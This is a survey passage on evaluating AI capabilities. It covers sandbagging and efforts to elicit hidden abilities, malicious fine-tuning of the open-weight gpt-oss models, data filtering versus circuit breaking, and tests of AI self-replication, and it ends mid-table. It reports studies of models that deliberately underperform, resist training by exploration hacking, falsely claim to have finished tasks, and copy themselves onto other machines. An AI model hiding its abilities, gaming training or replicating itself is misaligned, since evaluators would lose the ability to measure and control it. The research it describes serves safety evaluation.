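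*Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (2024) reported that small random changes to the weights could raise the scores of sandbagging models, and described this as a reliable signal. Taylor and colleagues tried a version of the method after the game. The best score with noise averaged about 1.09 times the original on tasks where a model was sandbagging and 1.04 times on tasks where it was not. Scores typically doubled for models that had only been told to underperform, so the method may work mainly on easier cases like these.

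**Training.** In the second phase, the blue team fine-tuned most of the models repeatedly on one correct solution to a task, written by a stronger model. Cedar's scores rose sharply, in proportion to how much it had been hiding, and always ended above its password level. The team ran out of time to train Yew or to try the method on the hacking exercises. When the researchers later used the method on those exercises, Oak improved by about 35 points. One demonstration was therefore enough to recover everything that Cedar and Oak had been trained to hide.

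The demonstration had to come from the right task, though. Training Cedar on a science question also improved its hacking and its tic-tac-toe, but training Oak on other tasks barely improved its hacking. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests, which had worked on sandbagging models in earlier studies, improved none of them and generally lowered their scores.

### Whether training revealed an ability or taught one

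Training on the single demonstration also improved some models that had no hidden capability. Baobab gained ten points on the science questions, and the trusted 8B model gained ten on a set of reasoning puzzles. Oak gained 35 points on the hacking exercises, but its password raised its score by only 13, which gives a recovery score R of about 2.7. Either the password did not bring out everything Oak could do, or the training added new capability.

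Part of the gain may come from the method itself. The investigators trained for many rounds on the same solution and kept the round with the highest evaluation score, which favours lucky results. In tic-tac-toe, training more clearly taught the models to win rather than uncovering an ability they already had. Most models reached nearly 100% after training, but their opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by copying the moves in the demonstration.

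Other results look more like elicitation. The 8B model improved as much on the reasoning puzzles after a demonstration of programming as after a demonstration of the puzzles themselves. The programming demonstration is unlikely to have taught it how to solve the puzzles. It may have learned to work more carefully or to present its answers better, which would count as bringing out an ability it already had.

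Training on a weak teacher's answers is a better test of hidden capability, because a model cannot learn from its teacher what the teacher doesn't know. In *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) used models that withheld security flaws they had found in computer code. The teacher was a small model that found about 8% of the difficult flaws. After two short training steps on the teacher's answers, a password-locked model went from reporting under 1% of these flaws to reporting 61%, so it must already have had nearly all of that ability.

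The most direct evidence comes from experiments that restore hidden abilities without training. Tan and colleagues used several methods to hide three small open-weight models' ability to answer school-level science questions, then changed the models' internal activity while they ran. In 28 of 33 runs, a single change restored the ability, with a median recovery of 96%. The weights stayed the same, and the change was identical for every question, so it could not have supplied the answers. The researchers calculated the change by comparing the model's activity with and without the secret condition. An evaluator who doesn't know that condition could not make this comparison, so the method is more useful for showing that hidden abilities exist than for finding them.

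The definitions don't settle the borderline cases. Greenblatt and colleagues don't count an ability as one the model possesses if it appears only after fine-tuning. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) suggest, as heuristics, that a capability is latent if the model succeeds on a similar prompt or if a model with nearly the same weights succeeds. Under the second heuristic, Baobab's ten points could count as a latent capability, depending on how similar the weights have to be.

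An evaluator who only wants to avoid underestimating a model may not need to know which explanation is right. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train the model on the task being tested without first trying to prove that it is sandbagging, because this training removes both deliberate and accidental underperformance. Proof would still matter to anyone deciding whether the model is trustworthy. Training can also push a score above or below what the model could do before. When Finke and colleagues gave the same kinds of training to the original model, which was hiding nothing, the share of difficult flaws it reported fell from 71% to between 24% and 32%.

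### When elicitation can limit risk

Redwood Research's definition of a capability evaluation requires an upper bound, and it distinguishes two things that elicitation has to bound. The first is what a human attacker could get the model to do. That bound depends on how the testers' labour and skill compare with the attacker's. The second, for which hidden abilities matter, is what the model might do in use that it did not do in the test.

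Developers who rely on prompting alone have to argue that the model is not sandbagging. Redwood Research suggests three kinds of evidence: the model can't think of ways to sandbag, its scores follow the trend of earlier models, and it does better on easy problems than on hard ones, as models usually do. Cedar weakens the third kind, because it copied the profile of a real weaker model. The first is also getting harder to claim, because some leading models reasoned explicitly about holding back when Jang and colleagues gave them enough information about their training.

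The alternative is to train the model on the dangerous task, and then the argument depends on three assumptions.

1. *The model would also underperform on the training tasks.* Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks, trains on five and tests on the rest. If the model sandbags on only one task and it falls in the test set, the training never touches the problem. Oak behaved in this way.
2. *Underperforming costs the model something in training.* This fails if the model's best work is better than its teachers can demonstrate or recognise. Human demonstrations may also be unsuitable. In one set of research-engineering tests, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human experts did, so training them to work like people might have made them worse.
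3. *Training then removes the underperformance.* A single example was enough for Cedar, but reinforcement learning can reward only what the model actually tries. A model could "exploration hack", which means avoiding successful actions so that the training never reinforces them.

Redwood Research also describes a dilemma for a sandbagging model. If it underperforms on many tasks, ordinary training is likely to remove the sandbagging, and if it underperforms on only a few, the gap is easier to notice. The auditing game supports the first claim, since training on most of the tasks unlocked Cedar's performance on the others. It gives weaker support to the second, since the blue team noticed oddities in Oak's hacking but could not rule out an innocent explanation.

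### Models that resist training

The locked models of 2024 had no special protection against elicitation. Jang and colleagues tested the third assumption by training models to resist reinforcement learning. On programming tasks, one model passed about 65% of the checks normally and about 20% when it was underperforming. Reinforcement learning left the lower figure roughly unchanged, although it recovered the ability of a more lightly trained version. Another model became less accurate on multiple-choice biology questions under training that rewarded accuracy.

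Training on demonstrations restored abilities that training on rewards had failed to restore. The programming ability returned after about 100 training steps on good examples from a smaller model, and the biology model recovered after ten steps on correct examples. An AI monitor given only the final answers could distinguish the underperforming models from models that were actually weak. The monitor's success contrasts with the auditing game, possibly because these models followed a strategy for doing badly instead of imitating a weaker model.

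Finke and colleagues tried to make a model that would resist both prompting and training. After ten rounds of questioning by another AI model, an ordinary password-locked model reported 39% of the difficult flaws, while theirs reported none. After 64 steps of training on unrelated conversations, the ordinary model reported 31% and theirs 3%. Their model could still find the flaws, since it named them in its private reasoning about as often as the original model did. Someone who had stopped training at 64 steps would have wrongly concluded that it could not. After 512 steps it reported 40%, and with still more training it became incoherent. Finke and colleagues do not claim that their model would resist stronger methods, and anyone able to read its reasoning could have discovered the hidden ability.

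The second assumption has had a more encouraging test. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*, a 2026 conference paper, tests whether supervisors weaker than the model can recover its abilities in mathematics, science and competitive programming. Demonstrations from a moderately weaker supervisor recovered nearly everything. When the supervisor was much weaker, demonstrations disrupted the sandbagging, and reinforcement learning then closed the remaining gap. Reinforcement learning alone almost always taught the model to exploit flaws in the scoring. These results depended on the model being unable to tell training from real use, because otherwise it could perform well in training and sandbag afterwards. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations* notes that the tasks were also short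 and single-step, whereas a long project offers many more chances for subtle sabotage.

### Trained and chosen underperformance

All of these models underperformed because people had trained or instructed them to. Redwood Research raises the possibility that a model which sandbags for its own reasons may do so by a different mechanism, so elicitation might not work as it did on these models. It answers that "do not sandbag" is a simple lesson, much like "do not refuse", so a few examples should teach it whatever the mechanism, and that successful tests on varied models would support this. The tests so far are mixed. Tan and colleagues made a change inside their models that worked on three kinds of hidden ability but failed completely on a fourth, which needed another method. The change was not fine-tuning, but the results show that whether an elicitation method works can depend on how the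 ability was hidden.

Taylor and colleagues accept that capabilities may be easier to elicit from password-locked models than from models that sandbag by choice, which could adapt to whatever the evaluators try. But they also suggest that password-locked models could be harder to detect. Cedar did not have to work out when or how to underperform, whereas a model without such training might have to reason about it in text that a monitor can read.

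There is some evidence that models underperform without being trained to do so. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 finding that leading models did worse when their prompts led them to expect retraining or shutdown if they showed high ability, and found that automatically refined prompts made the effect much stronger. In these cases the prompt supplied the motive. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which some leading models schemed spontaneously, including by strategically underperforming. In the tests by Jang and colleagues, models could reason about holding back but were less inclined to act on that reasoning.

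If a model underperforms on purpose, its wrong answers could in principle prove that it knows the right ones. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) takes this idea from neuropsychologists, who use it to identify patients faking memory loss. Someone who knows nothing should get about 25 out of 100 four-option questions right by guessing. A score of 10 or less would happen by chance less than once in a thousand attempts, so someone who scores that low is probably recognising the correct answers and avoiding them.

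Small language models that were told to underperform did not show this pattern. One of them, Llama-3-8B, instead favoured particular positions in the list of options. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the positions, a model that does this will score close to 25%, the same as random guessing. So although a score far below chance is good evidence of a hidden ability, a score at chance does not show that the ability is missing.

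## Open-weight models: fine-tuning that reveals a capability or creates it

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train them further, and the developer can neither recall the copies nor see what people do with them. Before publishing the weights, the developer therefore has to decide how much retraining to allow for when judging what it is releasing. If a little retraining only removes the model's refusals, the dangerous ability was already in the weights. The developer has released something closer to a good starting point for further training if an attacker would still have to teach the model the dangerous skill.

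### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight language models, in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company's researchers tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could before its release, which they call malicious fine-tuning. Developers of earlier open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, which is poor evidence of how a copy will behave after someone retrains it.

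The researchers imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. They then trained one version for biology, with a web browser and practice material that included finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. They trained another for hacking on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden piece of text.

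They compared the results with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking). The comparison with o3 mattered because OpenAI had already judged that o3 was below "High", the level in its safety policy at which a model could, for example, give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

**Biology.** The released model scored zero on long written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat because it refused to answer. The retrained version scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. It still scored below the experts at finding errors in protocols, even though the researchers had built training data to address that weakness. It beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that rarely appears in print, but did worse on the other three internal tests. On four tests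 from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it roughly matched o3 on average and beat DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser by about three to five points.

Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the removal of refusals, which revealed a latent capability, and to the browser, which was mainly a new affordance. The initial score of zero measured only the model's refusals, so the rise to above the experts' score is weak evidence that fine-tuning taught the model any biology.

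**Hacking.** The original model had never refused on the hacking tests, so there was no refusal training to remove. Fine-tuning raised its score on professional-level challenges by less than the margin of error, and no version beat o3. On five simulated networks, every model scored 0% unless the researchers gave it hints. The browser made little difference, because the retrained model did not try to use it in 74% of cases and found something helpful with it in only 4%. Most of the failures had little to do with hacking itself. The model managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up on promising approaches too early. OpenAI had already trained it extensively in general skills of this kind.

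The researchers also tried having the model imitate a stronger model's solutions, and having it choose the best of several possible next moves. Neither method added more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts while searching a private copy of some software for flaws, but so many failures on a live system would probably get them detected.

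According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that the retrained model did not reach High in either field. On most of the biology tests, at least one other open-weight model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. Wallace and colleagues accept that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability, and their findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the models.

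The comparison probably makes gpt-oss look too dangerous relative to rival open-weight models, because the researchers did not retrain the rivals, which might also have improved. Other weaknesses tend to make gpt-oss look less dangerous than it is. The training sets were fairly small, the scaffolds were simple, and the researchers did not try restoring the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Their result is therefore an estimate of what a strong attacker could do, and Barnett and Thiergart's doubts about upper limits apply to it.

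Comparing a model with existing ones can also hide a gradual rise in risk. If each release is only slightly more capable than the last, every developer can truthfully report a small increase even as the series reaches High. Wallace and colleagues therefore want developers to consider absolute risk too. The baseline has already risen considerably. Zhang (2026) notes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that an open-weight DeepSeek model of December 2025 outscored OpenAI's GPT-5 on many reasoning benchmarks. The reassuring results for gpt-oss may not hold for its successors.

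### Suppressed knowledge and missing knowledge

A developer who worries about retraining can try to remove the dangerous knowledge from the model. "Unlearning" methods change the weights after the main training so that the model no longer produces the unwanted information. Alternatively, the developer can filter the training data so that the model never learns it.

OpenAI mildly filtered the training data for gpt-oss, removing some hazardous text and cutting several biology datasets by about half. To test whether the cut mattered, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability whose data had not been cut in the same way, after training both in the same way not to refuse requests. The two did about equally well on biology, so the cut apparently made little difference.

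O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered much more thoroughly. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on the same amount of text. One model was trained on unfiltered text. For the others, they searched the training documents for 6,178 technical terms, such as the names of viruses and laboratory methods. The stricter filter removed every document with at least two of these terms, about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. The looser filter did the same in the main stage, but in a shorter final stage it used a small language model to keep flagged documents that looked harmless.

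O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with multiple-choice questions about dual-use biology, which stand in for truly dangerous knowledge. Many of the questions were easy to guess, and always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. After the researchers removed 405 questions that three other models could answer without seeing the question itself, the unfiltered model got 43% right and the filtered models 34–35%, compared with 25% for random guessing. In a harder version, where the model had to judge each answer without seeing the alternatives, the filtered models did no better than chance, though filtering hardly reduced their general knowledge.

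For comparison, the researchers applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This method trains a model so that text on the forbidden subject produces scrambled internal activity. Circuit breaking initially hid the knowledge about as well as filtering did, but their results diverged when the researchers trained the models further.

| Safeguard | Further training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier methods of unlearning and tamper resistance | Several hundred steps or fewer | The safeguard fails |
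| Circuit breaking | Wikipedia text unrelated to the subject | The safeguard quickly fails |
| Filtered training data | The same Wikipedia text | No change |
| Filtered training data | 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant biology | Substantial resistance throughout |

The model's recovery after training on unrelated Wikipedia articles is the best evidence that circuit breaking only suppresses an ability. Those articles could not have taught the model specialised virology, so it must have retained that knowledge after circuit breaking. Recovery after training on relevant text is more ambiguous, because the text might have supplied the missing facts. The same problem arose in the UK auditing game.

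The filtered models behaved as if they lacked the knowledge. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore it, and fine-tuning on a large amount of relevant text did not fully restore it either. To check whether the filtered models were merely unused to multiple-choice tests, O'Brien and colleagues trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on nearly 99,000 other test questions. Both gained about two points, so the gap between them remained.

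This is strong evidence about a narrow case. The models were small, weaker than others of their size, and tested only on factual questions. A better retraining method might have recovered more. Filtering may also work only for certain kinds of ability. Other researchers removed toxic text from training data, but the resulting models did not reliably resist tampering. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise facts that appear in few documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with harmful requests, which a model can show without special knowledge.

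A filtered model can also use facts that somebody else provides. When the researchers put a passage containing the answer in the prompt, the filtered models did well on 1,000 new questions. Circuit breaking made models much worse at this, so combining it with filtering gave better protection, but no combination withstood fine-tuning and a helpful passage together. Under the rule Greenblatt and colleagues used for password-locked models, success with the passage would not count as a latent capability, because the prompt supplies the knowledge being tested. The filtered model can apply information from a biology paper in its prompt but cannot supply that information itself. Filtering therefore offers little protection against an attacker who already has the paper, although O'Brien and colleagues point out that such a person could also read it without the model's help.

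### Drawing the line by steering or by sampling

Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026) distinguish latent from absent capabilities without looking at the training data. They say a model has a capability if its average performance stays well above a baseline when the questions and prompts change slightly. The capability is latent if prompting or "steering" can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. Steering, which Tan and colleagues used, means altering a model's internal activity while it runs, without changing its weights.

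Their experiments transfer an ability between models by steering. They take two versions of one model, one that shows the ability and one that does not, and record the average difference in their internal activity on a small set of prompts. They then translate this difference into the internal format of another model and add it to that model's activity as it runs. Adding a difference taken from a smaller model raised Qwen3-14B-Base's score on a mathematics test from 61.1% to 71.3%. The version that had completed the developer's full later training scored 67.8%. The same difference is added for every question, so most of the mathematical ability must have been in the base model already.

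*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* defines capability by how often a model solves a particular problem within a fixed number of attempts. Problems with a success rate below about 2.3% belong to the "Null Set", where the model effectively lacks the capability. The "Feasible Set" begins at 12.5%, the rate at which eight attempts produce one correct answer on average, and problems in between are "transitional". A model that succeeds 12.5% of the time will still fail all eight attempts about a third of the time.

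Suppose that a model solves a dangerous task once in 1,000 attempts on average. The chance of at least one success in a batch of 1,000 independent attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.001)<sup>1,000</sup> ≈ 0.63

so about 63% of such batches contain a success. Someone who stops after 128 attempts will see a success only 12% of the time, while someone who makes 3,000 attempts will see one 95% of the time. The task falls deep inside the Null Set, yet a patient attacker would probably solve it.

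Real attempts are less independent than this, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. In their estimate for 367 attempts, Wallace and colleagues replaced the number of attempts *k* with *k*<sup>α</sup>, where α describes how closely the attempts resemble one another. If α were 0.8 (an invented value), 1,000 attempts would count as about 250 independent ones, and the 63% would fall to 22%.

The attacker must also be able to tell which attempt succeeded. This is easy in a hacking challenge, because the player knows whether they have found the hidden text. A thousand laboratory protocols of which only one works are far less useful, because the attacker would have to test each at the bench. A success rate that is high enough to be useful in hacking can therefore be nearly useless in biology.

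*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* uses its thresholds to argue that reinforcement learning creates new capabilities. A model that gets each of five steps right 30% of the time completes the whole chain about 0.24% of the time (0.3<sup>5</sup>), which puts the task in the Null Set. If training raises each step to 70%, the whole chain succeeds 17% of the time and enters the Feasible Set. To test this, the researchers trained models only on single operations in unfamiliar algebraic systems, then gave them problems of two to five operations. Success rates on these longer problems correlated with the product of the success rates on the individual steps, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96.

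Balasubramanian and colleagues describe a similar process in the opposite terms. They think steering, like much of the training that follows a model's initial training, makes successful lines of reasoning more likely without adding new ones. The two papers largely agree about the mechanism but disagree about whether a very small chance of success counts as a capability. On the five-step task, the untrained model would have about a 91% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 independent attempts. Training therefore created the capability for someone limited to eight attempts, but revealed it for someone who can make a thousand.

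Neither definition handles the circuit-broken model well. If a version of it resisted every prompt and every attempt at steering, and failed all of a thousand tries, but recovered after training on Wikipedia articles, both definitions would classify its knowledge of virology as absent. They treat the weights as fixed, but anyone who downloads the model can change them.

### Measuring latency by the attacker's costs

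Harding and Sharadin suggested that the computing power needed for fine-tuning could measure how hard an ability is to elicit. A developer could make this a practical test by describing a particular attacker and counting an ability as latent if that attacker could afford the fine-tuning that elicits it. Zhang's paper, written for a master's degree at Tsinghua University, provides the attacker descriptions that such a test needs, though it does not define latency this way.

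Zhang describes an attacker by six attributes: technical skill with AI, knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, equipment, money and time. Each attribute has four or five levels. Only the top two of the five levels of technical skill include changing a model's weights. The levels for money run from under $1,000 to over $10 million, and fine-tuning on the scale of the gpt-oss study falls in the second-highest, $1 million to $10 million. Zhang recommends that evaluators match their methods to the attacker, for example by using only prompts to simulate an unskilled person and adding fine-tuning to simulate an expert.

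Two hypothetical attackers from the paper can be used to show how the test would work. One is a microbiology graduate student who works alone for several months, with access to a university laboratory and less than $1,000 to spend. The other is a criminal group of five people who have between $50,000 and $1 million, can build software around a model and want to finish within a week. Neither can retrain a model's weights, so any capability gpt-oss gained from its expensive training in biology or hacking would not be latent for either of them.

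Removing refusals also requires changing the weights, but Wallace and colleagues note that people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models, so the student and the criminals can download one. Once one expert has done the work and shared it, everyone else can get the result with almost no effort. A developer who considers only the named attacker's own skills will therefore underestimate what that attacker can get. Often the relevant skills are those of the most capable person willing to publish the result.

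Data can become cheap in the same way. O'Brien and colleagues' longest attack on the filtered models took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, roughly 0.2% of the processor time needed to train one of the models. An attacker who could do that much could easily afford to continue. The researchers expect good training material to be harder to obtain than processor time, and they cite a cost of over $200,000 for creating the collection of documents and test questions from which they drew theirs. That would be far beyond the student's budget, but the researchers didn't have to pay it because the collection already existed. Truly dangerous material is probably harder to assemble, although nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need.

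A more basic objection is that an attacker with enough money can train new abilities into a model as well as reveal existing ones, so for the richest attackers almost every ability would count as latent. The developer can limit this problem by comparing the cost of retraining the released model with the cost of getting the same ability another way, such as using a rival's model or training a new one. If the released weights save the attacker no money, the release contributes little to the ability. The test then measures what the release adds, which the developer needs to know, but it no longer shows what the model had learned before retraining.

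The answer also changes over time. Cheaper computing or a newly published dataset could make an ability latent for the student years after the release, when the developer can no longer do anything about it. A developer would have to estimate the attacker's future costs as well as current costs.

Zhang's levels are also hard to apply consistently. The student has little AI experience beyond ordinary chatbots, yet Zhang places the student on the second level, which describes people who run and control their own models. Whether someone can run a model could determine whether an ability counts as latent, because a person who cannot run a downloaded model gains nothing from its uncensored version.

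Most developers of open-weight models have not published even a rough description of the attacker they have in mind. Zhang surveyed the safety policies of twelve AI companies in April 2026. One of them, Magic, described a hacker as a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power, which is specific enough to test against. Others wrote only of "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" people, or did not describe an attacker at all. Major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, had largely published no such description, so outsiders cannot tell how much retraining those companies considered before they released their weights.

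## Self-replication: completing the steps and completing the whole

In self-replication, an AI agent copies a model without human help. It has to obtain the model's weights and the software that runs them, get access to a powerful enough computer, move everything there, and start a copy that keeps working. An agent that could do this repeatedly would be hard to stop, because people would have to find and shut down every copy.

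Evaluators usually test these steps separately. Weak agents almost never complete the whole task, so failed runs give little idea of how close they came. A fully realistic run would also involve real banks, cloud companies and other people's computers. Component tests avoid both problems and show which steps an agent can't yet manage. However, each test starts from a position the evaluator has prepared, which the agent might never have reached by itself.

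### Google DeepMind's milestones and bits

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (March 2024), Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to estimate an agent's chance of completing a task it had never completed in testing. In *Dangerous Capability Evals*, a talk about this work, Phuong (2024) describes an AI system that acquires enough resources to keep many copies of itself running. The tests covered parts of this, such as building a product people would pay for, or soliciting donations with a podcast edited to make a celebrity seem to ask for them.

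If the agent never finished a task, the researchers divided the task into milestones. They started the agent at each milestone as if it had completed the earlier ones, and multiplied the success rates:

P(task) = P(M<sub>1</sub>) × P(M<sub>2</sub> | M<sub>1</sub>) × … × P(M<sub>n</sub> | M<sub>n−1</sub>)

Suppose a task has three milestones and the agent passes each 10% of the time, so its chance of completing the task is 0.1%. A hundred complete runs would most likely contain no successes, while a hundred trials of each milestone would produce about ten successes at each, enough for a rough estimate.

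When the agent couldn't pass a milestone, a human expert helped it. The agent proposed several next actions, and the researchers sorted them by the probability the model gave each one. The expert took the first one that seemed likely to make progress. The researchers measured this help in bits, where one bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options. Choosing among ten equally likely proposals takes log<sub>2</sub> 10, or about 3.32 bits, so an expert who does this at five steps supplies at most 16.6 bits. Somebody choosing at random would match all five choices once in 100,000 tries on average.

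DeepMind's scoring rule gave more weight to the proposals that the model rated highly. Choosing the *i*-th proposal counts as log<sub>2</sub>(*i*(*i* + 1)) bits, which is 1 bit for the first proposal, 2.6 for the second and 6.8 for the tenth. Five choices of the tenth proposal would total about 34 bits, twice the 16.6 bits under equal weighting. The estimated chance that the agent would have succeeded alone is 2<sup>−bits</sup>. If the expert chose the first, first, third, first and second proposals, the total would be 9.2 bits and the estimate 1 in 576.

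As a last resort, the researchers had a human demonstrate the task and measured the probability the model assigned to the demonstrator's actions. Phuong hoped that the number of bits an agent needed would fall fairly smoothly from one model to the next. Developers could then plot the trend and predict when a model would complete the task alone, which a record of passes and failures doesn't allow.

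### How well the estimates predicted success

*Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) tested these methods on ten harmless tasks that agents could sometimes complete, to compare the estimates with real success rates. The study used GPT-4o, and GPT-3.5 for some easier tasks, with 100 complete runs of each task and 100 trials of each milestone. The expert method used three runs per task, with 16 proposals at every step.

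| Task | Complete runs with the right final answer | Milestone estimate | Expert estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submit the number 1, then keep doubling it | 96% | 95% | 0.4% |
| Calculate quantities of freon | 91% | 56% | 0.2% |
| Follow a trail of puzzles through folders | 79% | 39% | 0.4% |
| Work out who failed to give a gift | 48% | 32% | 1.7% |
| Modify and rerun a simple program | 3% | 0.1% | 0.8% |

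The milestone estimates, made by multiplying the milestones' success rates, were reasonably accurate when the researchers counted a run as successful only if the agent passed every milestone in order. The real rate fell within the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval in nine of the ten tasks. But an evaluator mostly cares whether the agent achieves the result. When the researchers graded only the final answer, the real rate fell outside the interval in seven tasks. The estimates were generally too low because agents often reached the right answer without passing the milestones in the prescribed order.

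The test was also somewhat easier than DeepMind's original method. Højmark and colleagues started each later milestone from one of the agent's own successful attempts, while DeepMind used solutions written by people. An agent may do better or worse continuing from a person's tidy work than from its own.

The expert method did much worse, and its estimates had little relation to the real success rates. Every choice adds at least one bit, even if almost any action would have worked, so each step at least halves the estimate. Choosing the first proposal eight times reduces the estimate to 1 in 256, or 0.4%, which is the estimate for the doubling task that GPT-3.5 almost always completed. Højmark and colleagues also point out that adding enough trivial steps to an easy task, such as printing "hello world", would make it need as many bits as a hard one. The two tasks would still have very different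 success rates, so no formula could convert bits into a probability for every task.

Both methods tended to underestimate agents, which is dangerous because an evaluator may then release an agent with too few precautions. Evaluators could still use the bits to tell whether successive models need less help with the same task, if the experts choose consistently.

### RepliBench

The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (April 2025) is a set of tests for the components of self-replication, with no formula for combining the results. The Institute's researchers worked backwards from an AI system spreading copies of itself across the internet. They used a version of fault tree analysis, an engineering method that breaks an event down into the conditions that would produce it, and arrived at four main abilities and 20 families of tasks. The Institute's announcement gives the number of individual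 tasks as 65 in its text and 86 in a diagram. Where possible, the tasks used simulated versions of services such as payment processors.

| Ability | Example of a task family | How the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining resources | Opening a cloud-computing account; passing an identity check with generated photographs | Good at using cloud providers' websites and cryptocurrency; some success at persuading simulated people to give money; all failed the identity check |
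| Obtaining weights | Copying weights to another server despite security measures | Struggled against the more realistic defences |
| Replicating onto computers | Deploying copies across a network that can then do the same | Struggled, especially to set up a robust copy from scratch |
| Persistence | Building a system to control a network of machines | Struggled to keep lasting access |

The Institute tested seven models. The best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on the hardest versions of nine of them. These scores are "pass@10", the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. If the attempts are independent, a pass@10 of 50% corresponds to a success rate of about 6.7% per attempt. With one attempt per step, an agent with that rate at each of four steps would complete all four in about one of every 50,000 runs. If it could try each step ten times and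 keep its progress, it would succeed in about 6% of runs.

The Institute claims that a model that can't perform every task probably can't replicate autonomously, at least in the way its fault tree describes. Developers can use such a result to argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous. The Institute doesn't claim that a model that can perform every task could also replicate autonomously.

Even the argument from failure depends on the fault tree including every practical route, much as DeepMind's estimates depended on the milestones. An agent that failed the identity check would find it hard to open a bank account, but it might get by with cryptocurrency, which the models handled well, or find a person willing to pass the check for it. The Institute also expected scores on this check to rise substantially, because image generators had improved since the tests.

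Models may have failed some tasks for reasons other than a lack of ability. Models sometimes claimed to have finished a task without taking any action, or ignored parts of it that seemed ethically dubious. Others refused to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated.

Scores then rose quickly. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time across 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. The leading models were still strongest at obtaining money and computing power and weaker at installing copies and keeping access to them.

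An average success rate across steps can hide a weak step that would stop the whole task. Suppose an agent succeeds at four steps 95%, 90%, 45% and 10% of the time. Its average is 60%, but if the steps are independent, it will complete all four in only about 4% of runs. The Institute judged that models released up to October 2025 were unlikely to replicate themselves in real-world conditions. They would have to complete several steps in sequence without anybody noticing, and the test tasks were simpler than their real equivalents.

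### Claims of complete replication

Other researchers had already announced complete self-replication. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, reported it for agents built on two open-weight models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba. Three months later, the same group at Fudan University in Shanghai extended the experiment to 32 models in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), and found that 11 succeeded at least once in ten trials. The best model succeeded in seven trials, and one small enough to run on a personal computer succeeded in three.

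These results seemed to contradict OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's own tests, in which stronger models had completed only a few of the relevant subtasks. Pan and colleagues suggest that the two companies had not elicited their models' full abilities, and note that the companies had published few details of their scaffolds. The Fudan scaffold prompted the model to list what it still lacked and to plan three steps ahead.

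The tasks also differed. Fudan's definition of self-replication requires a separate, running copy with the same abilities on a device "which it has access to". The agent's instructions included login details for a service that gave it a computer with a suitable processor, and its weights and start-up scripts were on a disk it could access. But Pan and colleagues omitted several necessary software packages from the list they gave the agent, so it had to work out what was missing. They also report successful runs in harsher settings, such as a target computer with too little disk space.

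Ten trials per model give only rough success rates. Seven successes in ten are compatible with a true rate of about 35% to 93%, and ten failures each by the other 21 models are weak evidence that they could not do the task.

A trial counted as successful if the copy was running and answered a tester's greeting. Passing shows that the copy worked at that moment, but not that it would have survived for long. The benchmark in *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) therefore grades replication and persistence on separate scales and requires copying to work in different computing environments.

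The research organisation Palisade removed one of Fudan's simplifications by making the agent break into the target computer. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tracked each run through eight milestones, from finding a vulnerable web application on the target to getting a response from the new copy. The table gives success rates excluding runs in which the model refused.

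| Model | Full control of the target | Working copy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 36% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 58% | 33% |

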